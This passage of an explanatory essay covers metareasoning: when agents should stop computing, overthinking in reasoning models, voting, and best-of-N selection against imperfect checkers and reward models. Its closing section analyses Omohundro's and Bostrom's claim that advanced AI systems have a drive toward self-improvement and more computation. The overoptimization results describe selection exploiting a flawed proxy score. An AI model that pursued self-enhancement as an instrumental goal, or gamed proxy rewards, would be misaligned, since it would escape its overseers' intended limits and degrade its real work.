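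Suppose move A is worth 60, and move B starts an attack worth 100 if it works and nothing if it fails. The attack works only if two independent conditions hold, each with probability 50%, so B is worth 25 on average. Checking either condition lowers the final score by 2. If a program checks one condition and finds that it holds, B is still worth only 50, less than A. Neither check can change the choice by itself, so a program that looks one computation ahead gives each check a net value of −2, stops, and gets 60.

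A program that planned further would check one condition, stop if it failed, and check the other if it held. The attack works a quarter of the time, so the choice would be worth

0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 60 = 70.

The checks would cost 3 on average, which leaves 67.

Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule can err only by stopping too soon, because whenever it would continue computing, so would the best possible rule. They also prove that stopping is right if the one-step rule would stop now and at every point that further computation could lead to. The example doesn't meet this condition, because after one successful check the rule would run the second, which has a value of 20 and costs only 2.

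A less extreme approximation considers any number of computations, but only about one option at a time. It would solve the example, since both checks concern move B. Hay and colleagues compared several rules on a choice among 25 options with unknown success rates, where each computation simulated one option once. Soon no single simulation could change the one-step rule's choice, so lowering the penalty for each simulation hardly improved its results. The rule that considered one option at a time did best overall.

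How much an agent should think on average also has a limit. Under the best rule, the expected number of computations is at most the value of learning everything divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, this limit is 10/2 = 5, and the best rule averages 1.5 computations.

However, the best rule can continue for much longer on a particular occasion. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. An agent simulates the second option until successes and failures differ by two. After each pair of simulations, there is a 4/9 chance that successes and failures are equal again and the agent knows no more than at the start. If starting was worthwhile, continuing is too, because the computation already used can't be recovered. The agent can therefore follow the best rule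 and still use more computation than the decision was worth.

### The cost of deciding when to stop

Finding the best stopping rule also takes computation, which may outweigh the rule's benefit. In the example with two conditions, a program that always checked both would get 70 − 4 = 66, while the best rule gets 67. If the computation needed to find the best rule lowers the result by more than 1, the program would have done better by always checking both.

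Exact solutions are practical in some simple cases. Suppose one option has a known value and the other succeeds or fails at an unknown rate, with every rate equally likely. If success is worth 1 and each simulation reduces the payoff by c, Hay and colleagues show that the best rule never uses more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations. When c is 0.001, that is 247, few enough for a computer to find the rule by working backwards from the last simulation. According to Tuisov, though, finding the best way to allocate computation is generally as hard as the original search problem.

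In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Lin, Kolobov and colleagues study agents that have to plan while the world keeps changing, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. They prove that metareasoning, or finding the best times to think, is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem, but it is still harder. The agent would also have to decide how much time to spend on metareasoning, which is another problem of the same kind, and so on without end. The construction in their proof also requires running the planner to completion to find out how its plan would change, so it saves no planning time.

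More accurate estimates of what a computation is worth run into the same difficulty. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) presents such estimates but acknowledges that the large amount of computation they require limits their immediate use. When Lin and colleagues had their agent look several thinking steps ahead instead of one, it did worse because errors in its predictions accumulated. This resembles lookahead pathology, except that the agent was predicting its own planning. A designer can also do the heavy computation beforehand, as Luštrek and Bulitko did when they calculated the best search depth for each region of a map.

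### Results in game search and planning

Short-sighted rules can still be useful. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, admit that the one-step assumption is "untenable in general". But their Othello program used the assumption to choose which positions to search, and it soundly beat an ordinary alpha-beta program with the same evaluation function while searching significantly fewer positions.

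Hay and colleagues applied the theory to Go. They argue that UCT, the standard method of Monte Carlo tree search, solves the wrong problem. UCT comes from the mathematics of slot machines, where every trial of a bad option costs money. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so UCT explores unpromising moves too little. It also has no built-in rule for when to stop.

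Researchers modified Pachi, a strong Go program, to choose which of its immediate moves to simulate by estimating the value of another simulation, while still using UCT below that level. When the estimated value fell below a threshold, the program played its move and saved the unused simulations for later in the game. On a 9 × 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of 1,000 games against Pachi's ordinary UCT version. The researchers were also using these matches to find a good threshold, so that figure may be slightly too high. Stopping early would lead to poor moves if the program had far fewer simulations, and the saved simulations added little when it had far more.

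The new program won partly by moving computation to positions where it was more useful. The matches don't show that extra simulations had made any move worse, or separate the benefit of stopping from the benefit of choosing better simulations.

Lin and colleagues tested a one-step rule on a grid of 100 × 100 squares, where winds help or hinder an agent heading for a goal. The table gives the average cost of reaching the goal with the agent's initial plan and with the best plan, excluding the cost of thinking. The figures for the first world come from the version in which the researchers varied the cost of thinking.

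| World | Initial plan | Best plan | Result with the one-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stays still while thinking | 1,089 | 104 | Better than every simple rule tested |
| Thinking and moving very expensive at the start | 979 | 114 | Large gain |
| Wind moves the agent while it thinks | 251 | 66 | Little gain |
| The same, with more ways to recover | 119 | 66 | Much better than in the third world |

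The simple rules, such as planning for a fixed time at the start or planning at random moments, could do well, but the right settings differed from one world to another. The one-step rule needed no such tuning.

In the third world, an agent that planned for one to three steps at the start and then never again did almost as well as possible. An agent using the one-step rule often did as well, but it sometimes thought for too long and the wind carried it to a square it had never seen. There it had no record of how quickly its plan improved with thinking, so it had to think again and could drift further off course. In these cases, the extra thinking worsened the agent's situation without making its plan worse.

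### Training language models to stop

A language model has no cheap way to calculate what its next thousand tokens are worth. Researchers have therefore trained models to acquire better stopping habits. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, adapted Russell and Wefald's formula into a reward for each piece of reasoning:

log P(right answer, with reasoning) − log P(right answer, without it) − γ × tokens.

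The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's own probability of giving the right answer, and γ is the penalty for each token. The researchers sampled four pieces of reasoning per question, kept those with above-average rewards, trained the model on them, and repeated the process.

They compared this with STaR, an earlier method that also trains a model on its own successful reasoning but doesn't penalize length. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 63.5% and wrote 146 tokens on average after the new training, compared with 61.9% and 215 tokens after STaR. A smaller model scored 50.1% and wrote 171 tokens, compared with 47.4% and 223 tokens. The researchers rescaled the accuracies before averaging them over several tests. The margins of error overlap, so the gains in accuracy are uncertain, but the 32% and 23% savings in tokens are clear. These models wrote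 a few hundred tokens, while today's reasoning models write thousands, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

Its reward also differs from the value of a computation in the original theory. Before the penalty for tokens, reasoning that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.01% to 1% gets a reward of 4.6, while reasoning that raises it from 40% to 80% gets only 0.7, even though the first rarely changes the model's answer. Tuisov shows that a logarithmic measure equals decision value when the task is to state probabilities that are scored by a logarithmic rule. But ranking computations by the information they provide can be arbitrarily bad when the task is to choose an action.

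Most reinforcement learning gives every token in an answer the same credit. If a model finds the right answer and then abandons it, this training discourages the good part of the reasoning along with the bad. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes DASH, a method that divides the reasoning wherever the model commits to an answer. It rewards segments that lead to a right answer, though less each time the model merely confirms that answer, and penalizes segments that lead to a wrong one. DASH can be added to existing training methods. The table shows its effect on a 4-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason.

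| Training method | Average of four mathematics tests | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.7% | 46.1% |
| GRPO, a standard method | 57.0% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with a bonus for short right answers | 56.9% | 45.9% |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.5% | 47.2% |
| DR-GRPO, a variant of GRPO | 58.1% | 50.3% |
| DR-GRPO with DASH | 59.5% | 47.5% |

With DR-GRPO, DASH raised average accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and left the length of the answers almost unchanged. It may still have prevented some harm, because the model abandoned an approach 41% less often. But accuracy fell by 2.8 points on AIME 2025, although DASH had the best result there according to the paper's conclusion. Adding DASH to GRPO raised the average by 1.5 points for a second model and 4.1 for a third. A gain in average accuracy might mean that a model loses fewer right answers or that it finds more of them.

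*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a method for saving tokens by training a model on its own shorter solutions, then applying reinforcement learning with a penalty equal to the share of tokens written after the first right answer. If a model first reaches the right answer after 3,000 tokens and finishes with that answer after 5,000, the penalty is 0.4. A model that corrects a wrong answer and then stops gets no penalty. The table shows average results on seven tests for the version of the method that saved more tokens on the main model, Qwen3-8B. The last column uses the prices from the opening example, a dollar per right answer and a cent per thousand tokens.

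| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Tokens, before → after | Net gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.9% → 48.3% | 7,619 → 5,918 | −0.9 cents |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% → 68.7% | 8,298 → 5,918 | 1.2 cents |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% → 72.2% | 7,294 → 4,372 | 0.3 cents |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B | 50.3% → 50.7% | 6,272 → 4,612 | 2.1 cents |

At these prices, the training is worthwhile for three of the four models, but the loss on hard problems is larger than the average. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B saved about 5,400 tokens per problem, but its accuracy fell from 68.5% to 62.4%, for a net loss of 0.7 cents.

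Blunter penalties on length reduced accuracy more. Qwen3-8B, trained with a hard limit that was lowered from 8,000 tokens to 4,000, averaged 66.9% accuracy with 5,434 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 55.5%. By contrast, training it only to omit the summary at the end of its reasoning cut tokens by 10% with no loss in accuracy.

The penalty applies only when the final answer is right, so it targets verbose overthinking. A model that finds the right answer and then abandons it loses the reward for being correct, as it would in ordinary training, but receives no extra penalty.

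### Stopping rules and the best possible stopping points

Other methods interrupt the model's reasoning without changing the model. Some end it once the answer stops changing. Caldarella and colleagues tested one such rule, which saved tokens but lowered accuracy and did not reduce harmful overthinking. Still others use a sign of the model's confidence. ThinkBrake, for example, compares the probability that the model will end its reasoning with the probability of the most likely word that would continue it. If these are 30% and 35%, the model is close to stopping, and ThinkBrake would stop it there if set permissively enough.

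*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules with the best stopping points anyone could choose in hindsight. The researchers ran each of six models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, 16 times on each of 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. They cut each attempt about every 256 tokens, sampled 16 answers at each cut, and found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy for that attempt.

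| Test | Thinking tokens after the peak | Fall in accuracy from the peak to the end |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

More wasted thinking did not mean more harm here. On MATH-500, nearly four-fifths of the thinking came after accuracy peaked, but it did little damage. On GPQA, less of it came after the peak, yet accuracy fell nine times as much. Most of the later cuts showed no change in accuracy, but among those that did, falls became more common relative to rises.

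The average fall of 9.0 points does not mean that stopping earlier would raise accuracy by 9 points. Suppose two attempts each have a 50% chance of giving the right answer halfway through, and one ends certainly right and the other certainly wrong. Average accuracy is 50% at both times, but the average fall from the peak is 25 points, because the first attempt peaks at the end and the second peaks halfway. Like the rate of harmful overthinking, this measure counts losses but not gains. Across the whole experiment, thinking raised accuracy from 36.3% to 72.3%.

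The optimizer's curse also accounts for part of the fall. An estimate from 16 answers is imprecise, and picking the highest of many such estimates favours those that are high by luck. The average fall was 11.1 points when the researchers used only four answers per cut, 9.9 with eight and 9.3 with twelve. If the overestimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers per cut, the fall with unlimited answers would be about 7 points. This extrapolation is rough, but the reported 9.0 is probably too high.

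Guan and colleagues next calculated how well an ideal rule would do if it could use all these results in advance. They considered three types of rule: whether to think about a question at all, what token limit to set for each question, and when to stop each attempt. Budgets in the table are shares of the tokens that full thinking uses.

| The ideal rule chooses | Budget to match full thinking | Highest accuracy | Budget for that accuracy |
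|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking or full thinking, per question | 71.4% | 73% | 94.2% |
| A token limit, per question | 35.0% | 76% | 87.2% |
| A stopping point, per attempt | 14.2% | 81% | 58.6% |

Choosing with hindsight which questions to answer without thinking raises accuracy by less than a percentage point over the 72.3% from full thinking. Evidently, thinking made these models do much worse on few questions. Most of the possible gain in accuracy comes from treating separate attempts at the same question differently. Between two attempts by the same model at the same question, the share of tokens after the peak differed by an average of 20 percentage points, so no single limit could suit both.

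The token savings also come partly from hindsight. If a model will fail a question however long it thinks, the ideal rule stops it immediately without reducing accuracy. A rule without the answer key cannot distinguish such a question from one the model would solve after 10,000 tokens.

The researchers then tested one published method of each kind, adapted to the same data. ThinkSwitcher predicts from the question whether thinking will help, Predictive Scheduling predicts how many tokens a question needs, and ThinkBrake stops individual attempts. All three fell short of the ideal rule of their kind at comparable budgets. Guan and colleagues plot these shortfalls as curves and call the room for improvement substantial, but give no single figure for it. Better rules could remove some of the shortfall, but the rest exists because the ideal rules use information that no real rule would have when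 deciding. The comparison also leaves out the computation that each method needs to decide when to stop.

### What a stopping rule needs to know

To save tokens, a stopping rule only has to detect when further reasoning is unlikely to improve the answer, not whether the answer is right. If a model has settled on a wrong answer that it would never correct, stopping it saves tokens without reducing accuracy. A stable answer may be good enough evidence that more reasoning is unlikely to help.

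To prevent harm, a stopping rule needs information about whether the current answer is right. Suppose a model has answered 100 questions and is right on 80. More reasoning would correct 25% of its wrong answers and make 5% of its right ones wrong. The model stops whenever its confidence signal is high. A good signal is high for 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, while a useless signal is high for 60% of both.

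| Rule | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop now | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Always continue | 5 | 4 | 81 |
| Stop on the good signal | 3.5 | 0.4 | 83.1 |
| Stop on the useless signal | 2 | 1.6 | 80.4 |

When a model stops reasoning, it keeps its current answer instead of the one it would reach later. Where the good signal is high, further reasoning would have made 3.6 right answers wrong and corrected 1.5 wrong ones, so the current answer is better in most cases where more reasoning would change whether the answer is right. Where the useless signal is high, further reasoning would have corrected 3 wrong answers and made 2.4 right ones wrong, so stopping loses more right answers than it saves. Stopping therefore helps only if the signal is a better guide to the right answer than the reasoning it replaces.

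If confidence doesn't affect the rates of repair and loss, stopping improves accuracy only when the answers it applies to are right more than 83% of the time, which is the balance point here. Answers selected using the good signal are right 92% of the time, compared with 80% for the useless one.

The threshold can be much higher. At the rates Chu and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B, the balance point is 95%. Charging for the next 256 tokens at the same prices as before lowers the threshold only to 94%. A confidence signal that is right 90% of the time would therefore stop this model too soon, on both accuracy and net value.

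A model's confidence may also depend on the same mistake as its answer. If it misreads a question, it can become more certain of a wrong answer as it reasons, and more reasoning from the same misreading will not help it judge when to stop. Checks that don't rely on the earlier reasoning, such as running the model's code on test cases, are more useful. But a check that takes as much computation as it might save has little benefit, unless it also keeps further reasoning from making the answer worse.

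## Whether these effects limit how much computation an agent should want

Stopping rules govern how an agent uses computation it already has. Search pathology and overthinking might also seem to show that an agent that cares about its decisions should refuse more computation past some point, even when it is free, because further thinking would make those decisions worse. This would weaken the well-known claim that almost any goal gives an advanced AI a reason to become better at thinking.

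### The claim that better thinking serves most goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including one to improve themselves. A drive is a tendency that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his conference talk on the paper, he reasons that a system with more efficient algorithms or a faster rate of learning will perform better from then on. His later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot with a drive to improve its search algorithms.

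Omohundro expected systems to deliberate carefully before changing their own software, because a change might subtly alter a system's goals, and the system would then work against its present goals for the rest of its existence. He also expected systems to remove their own irrationalities only if this didn't take too many resources. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the incentives are more complicated than the classic arguments imply.

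Nick Bostrom calls the same aim "cognitive enhancement". In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that many kinds of agent will want to be more rational and intelligent because this tends to improve their decisions and so helps them reach their goals. He adds that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. An agent may also prefer to know less if knowledge takes time, effort or storage, if others would treat it better for knowing less, or if its goal requires ignorance, as when a reader wants a novel's ending to be a surprise. Bostrom also mentions the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain after its larva attaches permanently to a rock. He thinks the reason for enhancement is strongest for an agent that has nearly unlimited goals and could become the first superintelligence.

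None of these qualifications covers thinking that makes the decision itself worse. In a footnote, Bostrom notes that information never has negative value in standard models, which assume that agents don't value knowledge for its own sake and cannot observe one another's internal states. If free computation could still do harm when those assumptions hold, his claim would need another exception, which could apply even to an agent with no rivals and no costs.

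### Leaving computation unused

The argument for a limit assumes that an agent will spend extra computation on more of the same kind of thinking, but the agent could use a different method or leave some of the computation unused. The table gives invented accuracies for two methods. Accuracy peaks early for the method that extends a single chain of reasoning and improves slowly for the other.

| Tokens | Single chain | Slow method | Best available within this budget |
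|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62% | 40% | 62% |
| 2,000 | 70% | 48% | 70% |
| 4,000 | 68% | 56% | 70% |
| 8,000 | 63% | 64% | 70% |
| 16,000 | 57% | 71% | 71% |
| 32,000 | 52% | 76% | 76% |

With 8,000 tokens, neither method does as well as the single chain did with 2,000. The agent can still get 70% by using the single chain for 2,000 tokens and ignoring the other 6,000. In general, if q(m, b) is the average decision quality of method m when it uses an amount b of computation, then an agent with a budget of B can get

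V(B) = the highest q(m, b) over all methods m and all amounts b ≤ B.

A larger budget adds options without removing any, so V cannot fall. This holds for individual curves of any shape, even if they all eventually drop to zero.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove a similar result about resources in general, including computing power. In their model, an agent assigns resources to different regions of the world, may leave some unassigned, and follows the best strategy its resources allow. More resources only add possible strategies, so they never make the agent worse off. They have positive value only if the best strategy the agent could hope for includes an action that requires them. However, the model assumes that the agent follows the best strategy, and the purpose of deliberation is to find a good one.

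The table also shows that an agent can have reason to stop thinking even when more thinking would not make its decisions worse. Raising the budget from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens does not help an agent that can choose how to use it, but the agent keeps its 70% accuracy. The same increase lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points for a system that can only lengthen its single chain and always uses its full budget. Going from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens raises the agent's accuracy by 6 points. But at the opening example's prices of a dollar per right answer and a cent per thousand tokens, using 32,000 tokens instead of 2,000 would cost 30 cents more for a gain worth 6 cents, so the agent should stop at 2,000. If the price fell below 0.2 cents per thousand tokens, it should use all 32,000. The agent has no reason to turn down a free budget in any of these cases.

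Studies of overthinking mostly measure a single column of such a table. A fall in that column shows that the method has a best length, but V would fall only if the agent could neither stop early nor switch methods. The table also has to be limited to methods the agent could follow when it decides. Stopping at the first right answer, which gave the high accuracies in the study by Caldarella and colleagues, doesn't qualify because it requires the answer key.

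### Several attempts in place of one long one

V cannot fall with extra computation, but it could stay flat forever if the agent had no better way to use it. One alternative to extending a single chain of reasoning is to sample several answers and take the most common one. In experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, this vote improved accuracy with a token budget that reduced accuracy when a single chain was forced to use it all.

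Voting can also do harm. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model answers each easy question correctly 80% of the time and each hard one 45% of the time. If all the wrong answers to a question are the same, adding votes makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, which raises accuracy on the easy questions and lowers it on the hard ones.

| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
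|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 42.5% | 66.1% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 36.7% | 67.8% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 15.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy approaches 50% as the number of votes grows. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) cites earlier work that found accuracy rising and then falling in this way on tasks of mixed difficulty. An agent that can collect 101 votes should therefore be willing to stop at 11, just as it might stop a single chain early.

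Another way to use several attempts is to prefer the short ones. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers per question from four reasoning models. The table gives their average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. The last column compares two ways of using up to ten parallel attempts. One stops them all as soon as the first finishes and uses its answer, and the other lets them all finish and takes a vote.

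| Model | Longest answer | Random answer | Shortest answer | Total tokens above which voting does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 28.9% | 47.7% | 63.4% | None in the range tested |
| R1-32B | 37.8% | 55.5% | 60.0% | 45,000 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.7% | 68.9% | 71.1% | 60,000 |
| R1-670B | 58.9% | 78.2% | 83.3% | 100,000 |

The accuracy gap between long and short answers does not show that length caused the errors, but a selection rule can still use the correlation to choose among answers.

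In three of the four models, the curves for the two methods cross, so an agent that used one method at every budget would lose accuracy at some budgets. It could avoid this by switching methods where the curves cross. Hassid and colleagues also tried taking a vote among the first three attempts to finish. This beat the full vote at every budget, by about 4% for R1-670B at 100,000 tokens. So a new method can raise the best available accuracy even where the existing curves have levelled off.

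Preferring short answers may not save computation, because the model has to start several attempts to find a short one. Accuracy rose with the number of attempts, except for a small decline for QwQ-32B when it used only the first answer to finish. On the 2025 AIME, that model's shortest answers were right 66.7% of the time, compared with 72.3% for randomly chosen ones, a difference of fewer than two problems. The models also used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on hard questions as on easy ones, so a fixed preference for brevity across different questions would be a mistake.

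### Choosing with an unreliable checker

If a program can check answers, a model can keep trying until one passes. With a perfect checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, extra attempts can only help. But most checkers sometimes accept a wrong answer. Suppose each attempt is right 30% of the time, wrong but accepted 10% of the time, and rejected otherwise. Only 75% of the accepted answers will be right, however many attempts the model makes, so it can't match a stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt.

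Stroebl and colleagues tested this on short programming tasks. They accepted a program if it passed a benchmark's standard tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether it was correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. For many of the weaker models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024.

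So far, more attempts have only stopped helping. They do harm if delivering a wrong program is worse than delivering none, which may be true when the program has a hidden bug. This harm is a loss in decision quality, separate from the cost of computing. In the table, each right program earns 1 point and each wrong program that the checker accepts loses 4. On the easy half of the tasks, each attempt is right 60% of the time and wrong but accepted 5% of the time. On the hard half, these figures are 2% and 3%.

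| Attempts allowed | Right, per 100 tasks | Wrong but accepted, per 100 tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 4 | 15 |
| 2 | 42 | 6 | 17 |
| 5 | 50 | 11 | 8 |
| 50 | 65 | 32 | −62 |

The model solves most easy tasks within two attempts. Later attempts are mainly on hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. More attempts still produce more right programs, but after the second, the harm from additional wrong programs outweighs the benefit of additional right ones.

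Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave models up to 200 attempts per task. With this penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they deducted nothing for computation. With a high enough penalty, making no attempts was best. At low penalties, some models did best with far more attempts. The tests covered only simple programming tasks and human-written checks, so the best number for current models could be very different.

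Instead of accepting the first answer that passes, a program can generate many candidates and take the one that a learned scoring model rates highest. The classic study is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed scoring model in place of human judges, treated its scores as the truth, and trained other models to imitate it. Selecting harder by an imitation's scores at first raised the true score and eventually lowered it. They found that the gain in true score from choosing the best of N candidates followed the curve

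gain = d × (α − βd), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N).

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from those the model normally gives, and α and β depend on the scoring model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.83 for 10 candidates, peaks at 1 for about 150, and falls back to 0.83 for 8,192. The cause resembles the optimizer's curse.

More data for the scoring model raises the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained scoring models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of two answers, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 prompts. The best true score for each scoring model grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, though for some models a curve in log M fitted about as well. In their theoretical model, the gain can be no greater than

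σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is the amount of selection (d² in the earlier formula) and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Five hundred times as much data thus allows only about 37% more improvement.

This bound levels off as K grows but never falls. Their proof also shows that if each score equals the quality an ideal reasoner would expect from the data, choosing higher scores cannot lower quality on average, because the average score of the chosen answers equals their average true quality. This is Good's theorem in another setting. Real scoring models don't meet this condition. Aouad and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 that reduced the harm by lowering uncertain scores or by combining several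 scoring models, although one concluded that combining them did not eliminate the problem. Aouad and colleagues report each scoring model's peak but not how far quality fell beyond it, so their experiments don't show how much harm excessive selection would do.

### When extra computation can still hurt

The claim that V cannot fall depends on three abilities that an agent may lack. One is the ability to stop, which includes keeping an answer it has already reached. An agent that knows it will always fill its budget with a single chain of reasoning should refuse an increase from 2,000 tokens to 8,000, even if the extra tokens are free. A developer who sets a language model's budget or effort level can make up for the missing ability by choosing a lower setting.

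The agent also has to know which method to trust for a given problem. Suppose it can use the single chain for either 2,000 or 8,000 tokens and chooses by testing each length on 25 past questions. The true accuracies are 70% and 63%, but in a test this small the longer chain will look better about 30% of the time. An agent that follows the test will average about 68%, so the option of a longer chain lowers its accuracy by about 2 points. With 400 questions per length, the agent would choose the wrong length only about 2% of the time.

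The agent loses because it treats a rough measurement as exact. With well-founded beliefs about the two lengths, it would correct for this, but its beliefs may be wrong, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of problems. An agent that has seen longer reasoning help on a thousand mathematics problems may reasonably expect the same on a question full of irrelevant detail, where longer reasoning does harm.

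Finally, other people must not treat the agent worse because it has the computation. The owner of the painting lost a sale because the buyer knew about the test, and an agent can suffer a similar loss even if it never uses the computation. If an insurer knows that a customer has a program for predicting claims, it may expect the customer to buy only if the program predicts high claims, and so raise its price. Even a customer who has never run the program could get the old price only by proving that they have no access to it.

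A rational agent can have good reason to refuse free computation when others would react to its having it, as Bostrom's footnote about transparent agents allows. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave such cases out because the world in their model responds to an agent's actions but not to the resources it holds in reserve.

### More computation or a better method

If an agent has all three abilities, free computation cannot have negative value for it, but the agent may still have no reason to seek more. An agent that knew only the single chain in the first table would gain nothing from a budget above 2,000 tokens, so it would have reason not to buy one even at a small price. It would gain more from learning the slow method or finding out why its long chains go wrong.

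Omohundro's argument concerns improvements of this kind. His chess robot wants better search algorithms, which is different from wanting to run its present algorithm for longer. The difference matters in the modified version of kalah. Where deeper minimax search chose worse moves, a faster computer would not have helped a minimax program that already searched to its best depth, but combining the estimates differently won more games at the same depth. Hassid and colleagues found a smaller effect in language models. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the shortest of ten solutions to each problem, and it averaged 57.9% on the three mathematics competitions. Training on randomly chosen solutions instead gave an average of 56.3%, and the model trained on the shortest solutions used 5.8% fewer tokens.

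Search pathology and overthinking therefore make computation less valuable to an agent with poor methods and give it more reason to improve those methods. Improving them also counts as cognitive enhancement in Bostrom's sense. He claims only that enhancement tends to help across a wide range of goals and situations, so an agent with a flaw it can neither repair nor work around would be an exception that doesn't refute his claim. Experiments on board games and small language models are weak evidence about how common such exceptions would be among much more capable systems.
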